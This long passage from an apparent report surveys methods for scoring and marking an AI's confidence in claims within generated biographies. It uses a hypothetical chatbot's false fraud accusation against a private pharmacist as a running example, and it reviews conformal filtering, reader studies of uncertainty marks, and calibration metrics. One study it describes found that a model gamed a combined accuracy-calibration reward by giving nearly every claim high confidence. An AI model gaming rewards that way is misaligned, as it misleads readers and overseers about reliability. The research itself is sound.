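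Asking a model to judge its own claims is easy but unreliable. When Zhang and colleagues asked Qwen to rate its confidence from 0 to 100, the AUROC was only 0.593, partly because a single rating covered every claim in the answer. When they asked it whether its claims were true, it chose "true" for 93.8 percent of them.

In *Can LLMs Detect Their Own Hallucinations?*, Kadotani, Nishida and Nishida (2025) had GPT-3.5 Turbo falsify one detail in a sentence, such as a musician's country, and then judge whether the sentence contained misinformation. It detected 21.9 percent of the false sentences when it answered immediately and 58.2 percent when it first reasoned step by step. Even with reasoning, it detected fewer than 40 percent of the false sentences about people, compared with more than 80 percent of those about geography and companies. It also did better on popular subjects. GPT-3.5 is an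 old model, but the result suggests that models are worst at checking claims about little-known people.

Training can teach a model to match its hedges to its measured confidence. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) samples many answers from a model, uses them to estimate its confidence in each assertion, and converts each estimate into a hedging phrase. Another model works the phrase into the sentence, and the first model then trains on the rewritten text. *LoVeC* (2025) uses reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs, to improve statements of confidence in long answers. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026) also uses reinforcement learning, to make the uncertainty a model expresses in words match its own uncertainty.

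"Faithful" here means that the wording matches the model's confidence, whether or not the claim is true. If nearly every sampled answer accused Tolvay of fraud, this kind of training would teach the model to state the accusation with little or no hedging. If only half did, the model would learn to hedge it. The training is also meant to leave the content of the claims unchanged, so even a low-confidence accusation would stay in the text.

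### Leaving claims out

A system can instead delete claims that score too low. *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) introduced *conformal filtering*, which chooses the threshold so that the remaining text has a statistical guarantee of factuality.

Suppose a developer has biographies of 99 people, knows which claims are true, and has a confidence score for each claim from one of the methods above. For each biography, the developer finds the lowest threshold that would remove every false claim. If Tolvay's biography were among them and the false claim about her conviction scored 0.70, the threshold for her biography would be just above 0.70. The filter would then also remove the true claim about her rowing if it scored 0.60.

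The developer sorts the 99 thresholds from lowest to highest and picks one by its position in the list, using a rule set out in *Conformal Policy Control* (2026):

> position = (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up

Here n is the number of biographies and α is the share of failures the developer will accept. For 99 biographies and α = 0.1, the position is 90. If the system applies the 90th threshold to a new person from the same population, there is at least a 90 percent chance that every remaining claim is true.

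This guarantee is stricter than 90 percent factual precision, because a text with a single false claim counts as a failure. It holds even if the confidence scores are poor, but the filter then deletes more. An empty text counts as a success, because it contains nothing false.

What the guarantee means depends on how the developer decided which claims were acceptable. If the developer accepted claims that retrieved documents supported, the guarantee is about support from those documents. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026) describes filters that can use such documents when scoring claims.

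The filter can remove most answers. *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers* (2026) tested it on GPT-6 Luna, using questions people had typed into Google. Without a filter, 65 percent of answers were fully supported. With a target of 95 percent, the filter left any text for only 17 percent of questions, and 89 percent of those answers were fully supported. Per 100 questions, fully supported answers fell from about 65 to 15, and answers with an unsupported claim fell from about 35 to 2. In *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, filtering with a 95 percent target removed between 69 and 96 percent of claims, depending on the model and the questions.

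### Why an average guarantee may fail for obscure people

The guarantee applies to the average over the whole population. If 80 percent of the people are famous and the filter fails for 5 percent of them, it can fail for 30 percent of the others and still meet a 90 percent target, because the overall failure rate is 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 30 = 10 percent.

Cherian and colleagues found such differences in Wikipedia biographies. In *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods* (2024), the failure rate of a single threshold varied with the popularity of the person's page, but it stayed steady when the threshold was adjusted for each case. In *Multi-group Uncertainty Quantification for Long-form Text Generation*, Liu and Wu (2024) found that using information about groups, such as whether a biography describes a man or a woman, improved the results within those groups without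 losing the overall guarantee. The problem also occurs with other subjects. In *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (2026), a single threshold was too strict for texts about inventions and too lenient for texts about landmarks.

These corrections need examples from the group in question. A developer can find obscure people on Wikipedia, but Tolvay has no page there, and neither do most of the people a chatbot might falsely accuse. The developer would need verified biographies of private people that state whether they have criminal records to extend the guarantee to her, and collecting those would raise privacy problems.

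### Accuracy against the amount of information

Some methods from 2025 and 2026 train or steer the model to be more selective, so that its text doesn't have to be filtered afterwards. The method in *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (Emmenegger, Olausson and colleagues, 2026) selects among whole answers. An external model scores each claim assuming the claims before it are true, and the system multiplies the scores. If nine claims about Tolvay scored 0.99 each and the conviction scored 0.3, the biography would score about 0.27. A version without the conviction would score about 0.91, so a threshold of 0.8 would accept only that version.

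The system can also decline to answer. In tests on biographies and mathematics problems, it gave the same kind of average guarantee as filtering but produced more useful answers.

In *Factuality on Demand*, Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026) let the user choose what share of claims must be correct. They had Mistral 7B write biographies, removed its least confident claims until each text reached a chosen share of correct claims, and then trained the model on the results. The table shows how many of its biographies of 183 new people reached the requested share.

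| | 80% correct | 90% correct | 100% correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 15.9% | 5.5% | 0.0% |
| Instruction only | 14.8% | 3.8% | 0.0% |
| Instruction and training | 18.7% | 12.6% | 23.6% |

Training the model helped, while telling the untrained model how confident to be did not. At the same level of accuracy, the trained model's answers also contained more supported information. But more than three quarters of its biographies still missed the strictest target. The lower targets would not keep the false conviction out of Tolvay's biography, because her original biography meets the 90 percent level with the conviction included.

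*The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) used probes to remove doubtful claims from biographies a model had written, then trained the model on what remained. For the same Mistral model, the share of supported claims rose from 29.6 to 76.6 percent, and the average biography shrank from 63 claims to about 11. A typical biography therefore went from roughly 19 supported and 44 unsupported claims to 8 supported and 2 or 3 unsupported ones. Refusals rose from 1 to 29 percent.

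### Tolvay's biography with marks

These methods can be combined so that readers see the difference between support and confidence. Suppose a search finds Tolvay in a public register of pharmacists. It also finds a staff profile on a pharmacy's website with the same registration number, so both pages are about the same woman. The profile gives her birthplace, home town, degree and first employer. No page confirms the other details, but the model repeats them in nearly all of 20 samples. The chatbot could then write:

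> Maren Tolvay was born in Halifax ● in 1978 ○, went to Ashgrove School ○ and has a degree in chemistry ●. She first worked for a paint manufacturer ●. She is now a pharmacist ●, lives in York ●, has two children ○ and rows as a hobby ○.
>
> ● A linked source about her supports this. ○ The model recalled this, but no source was found.

| Treatment | Claims | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Sourced | pharmacist | register of pharmacists |
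| Sourced | Halifax, York, chemistry degree, paint manufacturer | staff profile |
| Recalled without a source | 1978, Ashgrove School, two children, rowing | agreement between samples |
| Omitted | conviction for fraud | no source about her |

The system omits the conviction no matter how often the model repeats it. A mistake about her school would do little harm, so a warning mark may be enough if readers understand it. But she could lose a job over a false claim that she was convicted, and an employer who reads "she may have been convicted of fraud" still sees the accusation. Arve Hjalmar Holmen feared that people would assume there is "no smoke without fire", and readers could assume the same about a hedged claim.

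A rough calculation supports leaving the accusation out. Suppose that printing a false accusation does 24 times as much harm as printing a true one does good, where 24 is the weight that the test of medical advice gave to severe errors. Printing the accusation is then worthwhile only if the probability that it is true exceeds 24/25, or 96 percent. Among the 40 percent of claims that SpanUQ rated most certain, only 93.7 percent were correct, and accusations against private people are probably less reliable than the average claim. Hedging would not change the threshold much, because it would reduce both the harm of a false accusation and the good of a true one.

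A drawback of the rule is that a search can miss the court record or newspaper article that would prove a true accusation. But someone hiring a pharmacist can consult the professional register or request an official background check, and either is better evidence than a language model's memory.

The chatbot also has to avoid revealing what it left out. A note such as "one claim about a criminal conviction omitted" would repeat the accusation in another form. If every biography carried a general notice that the chatbot leaves out unsourced accusations, the notice would reveal nothing about Tolvay. If a user asks directly whether she has a criminal record, the chatbot can reply that it found no reliable source. It should not say that she has no record, because it has no source for that either.

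## What readers do when claims are marked

The marks in Maren Tolvay's biography are useful only if they change how people read it. A reader who learns that no source supports the name of her school might doubt it, look it up or stop relying on it, but may do one without the others. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, reviewed 18 studies of how people handle AI systems' errors. Nearly all measured reliance, but few directly measured doubt or checking.

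Most of these experiments used medical, logic or trivia questions, and none of the tasks in the review involved judging a biography of a real person. Their results are therefore indirect evidence about how readers would treat marks on Tolvay's biography.

### Marks on whole answers, steps and words

Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, tested whether it matters which part of an answer is marked. They gave 192 Americans, most of them graduates, eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. Each question came with an answer that GPT-4o mini had written in advance, and half of these answers were wrong. Participants could follow links or search Google before deciding.

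Everyone saw the same answers, but the display of the model's uncertainty differed between four groups of 48. One group saw no display, and another saw a bar with a single percentage for the whole answer. A third saw a diagram that split the answer into a main claim and the arguments for and against it, each with its own percentage. The last saw red shading on individual words, darker where the model had given the word a lower probability.

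| Uncertainty shown for | Agreed with the AI | Final answer correct | Confidence in own answer (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.4% | 65.7% | 4.25 |
| The whole answer | 65.7% | 61.7% | 4.09 |
| Each step | 66.9% | 64.6% | 3.96 |
| Each word | 73.0% | 64.8% | 4.16 |

Only the shading on words significantly changed how often people agreed with the AI, and it made them agree more. People who saw the shading accepted 57 percent of the wrong answers and 89 percent of the right ones, compared with 52 percent and 83 percent in the group that saw no marks. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that marks on words reassure people about the answer as a whole.

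The diagram reduced outside checking. People who saw it clicked a link for 32 percent of questions and searched the web for 25 percent, compared with 56 and 34 percent without marks. They did not agree with the AI more often, so they may have treated the diagram itself as a check. The size of the drop in link clicks is uncertain because the article also gives this group's rates as 12 percent for right answers and 20 percent for wrong ones, which is inconsistent with 32 percent overall.

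None of the displays significantly improved accuracy. One reason may be that the questions were too hard to settle with outside checks. One participant reported searching carefully and feeling very confident, but got only half the answers right. The percentages may also have been misleading, since nobody had calibrated them and models are often overconfident.

The experiment cannot show that the size of the marked unit alone caused the differences, because a diagram also looks very different from shaded words and the researchers obtained the scores in different ways. No group saw a separate mark on each factual claim, which is the kind of marking Tolvay's biography would need.

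### Disclaimers, highlights and unstated answers

A mark can make people more cautious about everything without helping them tell good advice from bad. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) measured caution and the ability to tell good advice from bad separately. Its 400 participants answered two logic questions from the American law school admission test and estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two jars. They answered each question, read advice from GPT-4o and answered again. The advice on the logic questions was right half the time.

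One group saw plain advice, a second saw the same advice with a reminder to verify it, and a third saw it with the model's less probable words highlighted. The fourth group read an argument or calculation that led towards an answer without stating it.

The researchers then looked at cases where the advice differed from the participant's first answer and calculated a ratio:

> appropriate reliance ratio = share of good advice followed / share of bad advice followed

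Someone who follows 80 percent of good advice and 40 percent of bad advice has a ratio of 2. If a warning lowers these shares to 60 and 30 percent, the ratio is still 2, because the person has become more cautious but no better at telling good advice from bad.

On the logic questions, only the reminder significantly improved the ratio. Highlights and unstated answers led people to reject more bad advice. People also seemed to reject more good advice, but that increase was not statistically significant. On the jar estimates, nothing improved the ratio. Accuracy on the logic questions rose from 36 percent before the advice to 46 percent after it, with no significant differences between groups. It would have reached 62 percent if participants had always chosen correctly between their own answer and the advice.

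The reminder's success is surprising, because Blanchard and colleagues found that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects of the methods they reviewed. In one study, a warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not change how much of its diagnostic advice medical students took. The general warning in the experiment on Napoleon's height and similar questions only slightly lowered belief in false answers. Bo and colleagues expect people to start ignoring a reminder that appears on every answer.

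More specific warnings may work better. The review describes a study in which people found more errors after reading about where an AI system tended to fail. A notice that chatbots sometimes invent crimes and attribute them to private people might help readers of Tolvay's biography more than a notice that chatbots make mistakes. However, the review includes no test of the more specific notice.

### What people think "confidence" means

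A percentage can also mislead people who misunderstand what it measures. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight Americans aged 16 to 29 about designs that showed a chatbot's confidence. Some thought a percentage was the probability that the answer was right. Others took it as the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant the chatbot had already checked its answer. Several switched between meanings during the interview.

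"90 percent" is correct for Tolvay's original biography, which includes the false conviction, if it means the share of claims that are accurate, but badly wrong if it means the probability that the whole biography is right. A reader who thinks the chatbot has already checked everything has no reason to look up the conviction.

The same researchers then ran an experiment with 5,151 American AI users. Each saw one screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about caring for a snake plant, a physics calculation or the dose of a blood pressure drug. Some answers were wrong, such as advice to water the plant every day. The screenshots showed a confidence label, a percentage, a speech bubble about confidence, source icons, source icons with confident or doubtful wording, or no indicator.

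High- and low-confidence labels appeared equally often on right and wrong answers, so they gave no information about accuracy. People still gave high-confidence answers an average accuracy rating of 3.77 out of 5, compared with 3.62 for low-confidence ones. Right answers also averaged 3.77 and wrong ones 3.62, so the labels and the answers' actual accuracy had about the same small effect on ratings.

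The type of indicator mattered even less, explaining no more than 0.4 percent of the variation in any rating. Initial trust was highest with confidence labels and lowest with percentages, although most interviewees had said they preferred percentages.

Once participants learned whether the answer was right, the type of indicator no longer had a significant effect on trust (p = .115). Trust was 1.9 standard deviations higher for right answers than for wrong ones. On average, trust fell by 0.57 points among people who had seen high confidence and 0.41 among those who had seen low confidence, so a chatbot that sounds too sure may lose more trust.

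Someone who reads that Tolvay committed fraud will probably never see a screen that reveals the truth, so the small effect on first impressions matters more for that reader than the fact that it later disappeared. The experiment may also have underestimated the effect, because participants judged a single screenshot and had no decision to make.

### Explanations, sources and contradictions

Sources give readers something to check, but they also make an answer look well researched. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested which effect is stronger. They gave 308 people eight difficult factual questions each, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. A fictional assistant called Theta answered half of them correctly. Some answers included an explanation, some three links, and some both.

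| Theta's answer included | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Links | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Explanations made people more likely to accept Theta's answers, right or wrong. Links made them more likely to accept right answers and less likely to accept wrong ones. People accepted many wrong answers even without explanations or links, because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong.

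Because the explanations argued for Theta's answer, unlike the peripheral details in Tolvay's biography, this experiment is only weak evidence of credibility spillover.

Three of the 12 wrong answers had explanations that contradicted them. One answer was that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but its explanation gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which makes the share about half. People agreed with the contradictory answers 70 percent of the time and with the other wrong answers with explanations 83 percent of the time. The two groups of answers were to different questions, so the contradictions may not account for the whole gap. Readers could similarly detect an invented prison sentence if it overlapped with years when the biography has Tolvay working in a pharmacy, but a bare statement that she has a conviction contradicts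 nothing.

### How often people check

Participants in this experiment clicked at least one link in only 26 percent of the cases where links were available. Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked and 45 clicked every time. When Theta was wrong, people who clicked gave the right answer 37 percent of the time, compared with 24 percent for those who did not. The people who clicked may have been more careful anyway, so the links may not explain the whole difference.

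The links also led to real and mostly accurate pages, which is better than many chatbots do. Some participants said the mere presence of links made Theta more credible. If so, a link to a page that does not support the claim could do harm, because most readers would never open it.

People seem to check sources more when somebody is watching. In an earlier study by Kim and colleagues, 16 people used ChatGPT while describing their thoughts to a researcher, and the rate of clicking on sources was 64 percent.

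In a survey of 1,000 American AI users by Warren and colleagues, 947 said they sometimes verified a chatbot's answers, 39 said they never did, and 14 said they always did. The most common methods were searching online and reading the chatbot's sources. Asking the chatbot for a confidence rating was among the least common. Warren and colleagues also asked how important it was to know when a chatbot was unsure about each of ten kinds of topic, including health, law and recipes, but none of these was information about another person.

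Records of real conversations are better evidence of behaviour than surveys. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, analysed 489,283 exchanges from two collections of chatbot conversations. In 368,644 of them, the user replied to a claim or recommendation that could be checked. A language model classified each reply as checking if the user asked for evidence or confirmation, challenging if the user disputed the answer, and accepting if the user carried on without doing either.

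Users checked or challenged the chatbot in 28.7 percent of these replies and continued without doing so in the rest. These checks and challenges were concentrated in certain conversations, so the average does not describe a typical user. The chatbots had often given users little they could check. About 32 percent of the answers referred to research, reports, experts or other outside authorities, but only 1.3 percent contained a written web address. Some users may have seen links that are missing from the saved records.

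The 28.7 percent figure could be too low or too high as a measure of checking. The records do not show who clicked a link or searched elsewhere. They also leave out answers the user did not reply to, so someone who asked about Tolvay, read the accusation and closed the window would not count. Some checks would achieve little, because a user who asks "Are you sure?" is asking the same system that made the claim.

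### Help with checking long texts

Readers of a long text must also choose which claims to check. In *U-Lens*, Mei, Liu and colleagues (2026) first asked 12 people to highlight doubtful passages in biographies and in explanations of events and scientific topics, all written by a language model. Exact dates, numbers, names and titles often made them suspicious. This suggests that precise details don't always make a text more convincing, although these readers had been told to look for problems.

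The researchers then built a system, U-Lens, that highlights and ranks doubtful words, sentences and passages. It explains what might be wrong with each one and suggests a way to check it. They compared it with a simpler display that scored sentences by the same method and labelled each one as having low, medium or high support. Each of 18 participants worked on two texts of the same type, one with each display, and could make five checks per text. Only some participants received biographies.

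Participants wasted an average of 0.13 of their five checks on passages without errors when using U-Lens, and 1.75 when using the simple labels. They also finished in 22 minutes with U-Lens instead of 29. They judged 72.5 percent of the checked items correctly with U-Lens and 62.5 percent with the labels, but this difference could have been due to chance. Every participant saw marks of some kind, so the study does not show whether either display is better than plain text.

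Greater caution does not always change what people do with a text. In *PaperTrail*, Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026) tested a display that splits a chatbot's answer into claims, matches them with evidence from scientific papers, and shows which claims have no support. Twenty-six researchers edited text written by a language model, once with this display and once with ordinary citations. They trusted the model significantly less with the new display, but they did not change significantly more of its text. Time pressure and a cluttered screen may have discouraged them from acting on their doubts. An employer in a hurry could notice a warning beside a claim about Tolvay and still let the claim influence a decision.

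### Whether marks lend credit to unmarked claims

Marks on some claims can also affect belief in the others. Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) studied this in *The Implied Truth Effect*, using true and false news headlines. Their first experiment had 5,271 participants. When some false headlines carried warnings, people rated the false headlines without warnings as more accurate than did people who saw no warnings. They presumably took the absence of a warning as a sign that somebody had checked the headline and found it true.

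In a second experiment, 1,568 participants said which headlines they would consider sharing. Without any labels, they would consider sharing about 30 percent of the false ones. When some false headlines carried a warning, the figure fell to 16 percent for those but rose to 36 percent for the false headlines without one. A third group also saw "true" labels on some of the true headlines, which made it clear that a headline without a label was unchecked. That group would consider sharing about 27 percent of the unlabelled false headlines, so the increase disappeared.

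In *Real Solutions for Fake News?*, Clayton, Blair and colleagues (2020) did not find the effect. Tags such as "Disputed" and "Rated false" lowered belief in the headlines that carried them but did not change how accurate people thought untagged headlines were.

Readers can reasonably trust unmarked claims more. The claims that the SpanUQ probe rated less uncertain were more accurate on average, so if a chatbot marked only the more uncertain claims as doubtful, the unmarked ones would be more likely to be true.

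But the average could mislead a reader about an accusation. Suppose a chatbot marks Tolvay's school and hobby as doubtful because the model's answers about them vary, but leaves the conviction unmarked because the model always repeats it. The marks would then cast doubt on two true, harmless claims, and the reader might conclude that the accusation had passed a check.

Marks could also make readers trust the unmarked claims less. News headlines come from many publishers, but a single model wrote the whole biography, so a reader who sees a school marked as uncertain may doubt the rest of it too. Mock jurors likewise trusted a witness less when she contradicted herself about peripheral details. An experiment could test this by comparing belief in the same unmarked accusation with and without warnings on the details around it.

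Comments from people who used U-Lens suggest that readers may also not examine unmarked claims at all. One participant said of a factual error in an unmarked sentence, "there is no way I would verify that sentence". Another did not read the unmarked text very carefully. Mei and colleagues report that 6 of the 18 participants worried that the suggestions could interrupt their reading or weaken their understanding of the whole text. But 13 said the system drew their attention to details they would normally have assumed were correct.

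The results with "true" labels support marking every claim, because readers then have no missing marks to interpret. One version of Tolvay's biography does this, with ● for sourced claims and ○ for unsourced ones. But if the system mistook the court record of someone with the same name for Tolvay's, it would mark the conviction with ● and link to a genuine document, and most readers would probably not open the link.

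## How to measure whether the marks are calibrated

A mark can mislead because the model's confidence does not match the truth or because readers misread the mark. A test therefore has to compare both the model's confidence and readers' beliefs with the truth. For example, a chatbot could attach accurate probabilities to every claim about Maren Tolvay and still leave an employer convinced that she is a fraudster.

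### Two scores for the model's confidence

*Expected calibration error* (ECE) compares confidence with the share of claims that prove true. An evaluator sorts the claims into bins by confidence, such as 0 to 0.1 and 0.1 to 0.2, and finds the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin. The ECE is the average gap, with fuller bins counting for more:

> ECE = (n₁/N) × |accuracy₁ − confidence₁| + (n₂/N) × |accuracy₂ − confidence₂| + …

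N is the total number of claims and n₁ is the number in the first bin. An ECE of 0 means confidence and accuracy are equal in every bin.

The *Brier score* needs no bins. It is the average squared difference between the confidence *p* in a claim and the outcome *y*, which is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false:

> Brier score = average of (p − y)²

Lower scores are better. Suppose a chatbot writes 100 biographies like Tolvay's, each with eight correct peripheral details, a correct profession and a false conviction. Of the 1,000 claims, 900 are true. If the model puts 0.9 on every claim, average confidence equals accuracy and the ECE is 0. The Brier score is

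> 0.9 × (0.9 − 1)² + 0.1 × (0.9 − 0)² = 0.009 + 0.081 = 0.09

Another model puts 0.99 on the true claims and 0.2 on the false ones. Its Brier score is much lower, at about 0.004, but its ECE is higher:

| Score | 0.9 on every claim | 0.99 on true claims, 0.2 on false ones |
|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0 | 0.029 |
| Brier score | 0.09 | 0.004 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 1 |

The model that gives the accusations the same confidence as everything else would rank first if ECE were the only measure. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) explains that ECE measures only calibration, while the Brier score also gets worse when confidence fails to separate right answers from wrong ones. *CALIBER* (2026), a study of confidence before and after reasoning, reports AUROC alongside both scores because good average calibration does not guarantee this separation.

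The Brier score also rewards honest confidence. If a claim has probability *q* of being true and the model states *p*, the expected score is

> q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The last term does not depend on *p*, so the score is lowest when *p* equals *q*. Statisticians call a score with this property a *proper scoring rule*.

Refusals complicate any such test. *ConfidenceBench* (2026), which uses four-option questions, counts a refusal as a random answer with 25 percent confidence, because leaving refusals out would make models that refuse mostly on hard questions look better than they are. In biographies, refusing is often the right response to a question about a private person, so it seems better to report the refusal rate separately.

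### Splitting the results by centrality, fame and harm

The ECE in the example is 0 because large errors cancel each other out. The table shows the results of splitting the 1,000 claims by kind.

| Claims | Number | Share true | Confidence | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,000 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Peripheral details | 800 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.1 too low |
| Central claims | 200 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.4 too high |
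| Professions only | 100 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.1 too low |
| Convictions only | 100 | 0.0 | 0.9 | 0.9 too high |

Results therefore need a separate figure for central claims, and preferably another for accusations, because the gap of 0.4 still averages claims about professions with claims about convictions. They should also show whether confidence was too high or too low, which ECE leaves out, because too much confidence in an accusation does more harm than too little confidence in a claim about a hobby. The labels "vital", "okay" and "less important" from Wanner and colleagues could provide a first way to divide the claims, although they reflect relevance to the question, not harm.

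Fame matters too. Liu and Wu had two older open models write biographies of 8,541 people who appeared in answers to real Google searches or in the accompanying Wikipedia articles. They adjusted the models' raw confidence scores with a standard method, fitting a curve to claims already known to be true or false.

For Llama 2, the typical gap between confidence and accuracy (the square root of the average squared gap) was then about 1.5 percentage points overall, but about 24 points in the worst of 77 overlapping subgroups. The people in that subgroup had few entries in Wikidata, a public database of facts. When Liu and Wu included subgroup membership in the adjustment, the typical gap in the worst subgroup fell to about 8 points, and overall calibration improved slightly.

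Models can also be more overconfident when the answer they choose is a famous name. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) found that models' accuracy on multiple-choice questions fell from 0.45 when they chose little-known names to 0.03 when they chose very popular ones, while their confidence stayed between 0.54 and 0.59. The drop may be smaller in free text, where the model isn't shown a list containing a famous wrong name.

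Popularity data can help correct the problem. *Popular but Wrong* (2025) adjusted confidence using the popularity of the question's subject, the popularity of the answer, and how often the two appeared together. Across six models and three sets of factual questions, ECE fell from 0.356 to 0.050, and average confidence in wrong answers from 0.765 to 0.254. For a biography, this could mean lowering confidence in a claim that Tolvay attended a famous university if no document mentions both.

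Accusations are harder to measure separately because they are rare. If one biography in 500 contained an invented accusation, an evaluator would need about 50,000 biographies to find 100, and the margin of error on their accuracy could still be as large as 10 percentage points. Asking directly about arrests and lawsuits would produce more accusations, but a model's confidence after a leading question may differ from its confidence in an accusation it makes unprompted.

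The test must also include people with real, well-documented convictions. If every accusation in the test were false, a model that gave 0 to any accusation, true or false, would get a perfect score.

### Results for long answers

Recent studies of claim-level confidence in long answers do not report results split by centrality or harm, but they show how far current methods are from good calibration overall. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*, Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) gave five models 500 requests for biographies. Each model answered every request once and then ten more times. Another model checked the claims in the first answer against Wikipedia.

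They compared several ways to calculate confidence. One averages the probability that each of the other answers implies the claim. Others build a graph that links claims to the answers that imply them, and score each claim by its position. "Closeness" is higher when fewer steps separate a claim from the rest of the graph, and PageRank is higher when a random walk along the links visits the claim more often. The table gives results for GPT-4o, which got 79 percent of its claims right.

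| Source of the confidence score | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support from the other answers | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.72 |
| The model's stated confidence | 0.09 | 0.20 | 0.61 |
| Closeness in the graph | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.73 |
| PageRank in the graph | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.69 |

GPT-4o's stated confidence had a lower expected calibration error (ECE) than support from the other answers but was much worse at separating true claims from false ones. PageRank separated them fairly well, but its scores are useless as probabilities because they add up to 1 across the graph, which makes each one tiny.

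Someone who knew only that 79 percent of the claims were right, and gave each a 0.79 probability of being right, would get a Brier score of about 0.79 × 0.21, or 0.17. Of the four methods in the table, only closeness did better. Across the five models, most methods rarely achieved an ECE below 0.1. Bouchard and colleagues conclude that the best methods are useful for ranking and filtering claims, but that poor calibration limits the use of their scores as probabilities.

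Training can make biographies more accurate without improving calibration. Liu and Wang (2026), in *Think Through Uncertainty*, trained Llama 3.1 8B to list its claims with a confidence for each before writing an answer. On biographies, the share of correct claims rose from 45.7 to 65.9 percent, but ECE worsened from 0.124 to 0.189 and the Brier score from 0.239 to 0.268. AUROC fell slightly on biographies, from 0.691 to 0.676, but rose from 0.541 to 0.667 on a set of more general questions.

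Liu and Wang say that the original model looked better calibrated on biographies mainly because it was often wrong and had uniformly low confidence. They rely more on AUROC because both ECE and the Brier score can favour a model that gives every claim the same confidence, equal to the average accuracy.

They also tried rewarding both accuracy and calibration in a single training stage. About 95 percent of the model's confidence scores then exceeded 0.9, whether or not the claims were correct. As training made more of the claims correct, the model could easily earn the reward by giving every claim high confidence. This is close to the example in which a model puts 0.9 on all ten claims about Tolvay.

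### Ranking claims within one biography

A high AUROC can also mislead if it pools claims from many biographies. Suppose a model assigns a confidence of 0.95 to every claim about 50 famous people, all correct, and 0.5 to every claim about 50 obscure people, half of them wrong. With ten claims per person, the pooled AUROC is about 0.83. But every claim within an obscure person's biography has the same confidence, so the AUROC for that biography is 0.5 and the scores don't help a reader tell which claims to doubt.

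Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026) measured both kinds of AUROC for more than 50 models in *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth*. Each of their six main tasks, such as multiplying matrices and translating DNA sequences, had a single exact answer, so scoring didn't require a fallible judge. For many models, the AUROC for individual items within one answer was between 0.45 and 0.7, often little better than guessing.

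Reasoning before answering made the models more accurate and reduced ECE by about 61 percent, but it lowered AUROC by about 23 percent. Amit and colleagues attribute the better calibration to the higher accuracy and find no separate benefit from reasoning. Adjusting confidence scores to minimise ECE could also make the ranking worse. These results for matrices may not hold for biographies, but a test of marks should report AUROC within each biography as well as across all of them.

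These scores all depend on what counts as correct. Across five models, the SpanUQ probe from Zhang and colleagues differed from its labels by an average of 0.11 to 0.13, but those labels measure a model's consistency, not whether its claims are true.

### The gap between model confidence and readers' belief

An evaluator can apply the same scores to readers by replacing the model's confidence with the probability a reader assigns to a claim. Steyvers and colleagues compared the two in experiments with 301 people in the United States. The models' internal confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.78. Readers who saw the models' normal explanations scored only 0.59 to 0.60, so the explanations failed to convey much of the information in the models' confidence. The readers' ECE was also much higher, and on multiple-choice questions their main error was trusting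 the answers too much.

In further experiments, the explanations started with words such as "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". Readers' confidence followed the wording closely. When the researchers looked only at the cases where the wording matched the model's internal confidence, readers were better calibrated and better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

However, this was a simulation based on selected responses, because no group saw matched wording throughout. Readers' answers to the multiple-choice questions also did not become more accurate, probably because most readers didn't know enough to replace a doubtful answer with a better one. An employer who doubts the claim that Tolvay was convicted has an easier task, since they can ignore it or request a background check.

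An evaluator can compare readers' belief with a mark's accuracy whether the mark is a symbol or a percentage. For ● (sourced) and ○ (no source found), the evaluator can find the share of claims with each mark that are true and ask readers how likely they think those claims are to be true. If 95 percent of ● claims are true but readers give them an average probability of 80 percent, readers trust the mark too little.

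### False trust

Some studies ask readers only whether they think an answer is right. *False trust* is the share of the answers they judge correct that are actually wrong:

> false trust = wrong answers judged correct / all answers judged correct

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, used this measure with high school graduates. Each person judged eight answers from the model DeepSeek R1 to difficult mathematics, physics and chemistry problems. Half of the answers were wrong, and participants earned a bonus for each correct judgment. Five groups of 25 saw different explanations.

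| What readers saw | False trust | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 47.3% | 54.2% | 60.4% |
| Argument for the answer | 43.9% | 58.0% | 74.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 40.9% | 46.9% | 67.7% |
| Summary of the model's reasoning | 43.6% | 51.0% | 66.0% |
| Full reasoning | 41.9% | 54.0% | 75.0% |

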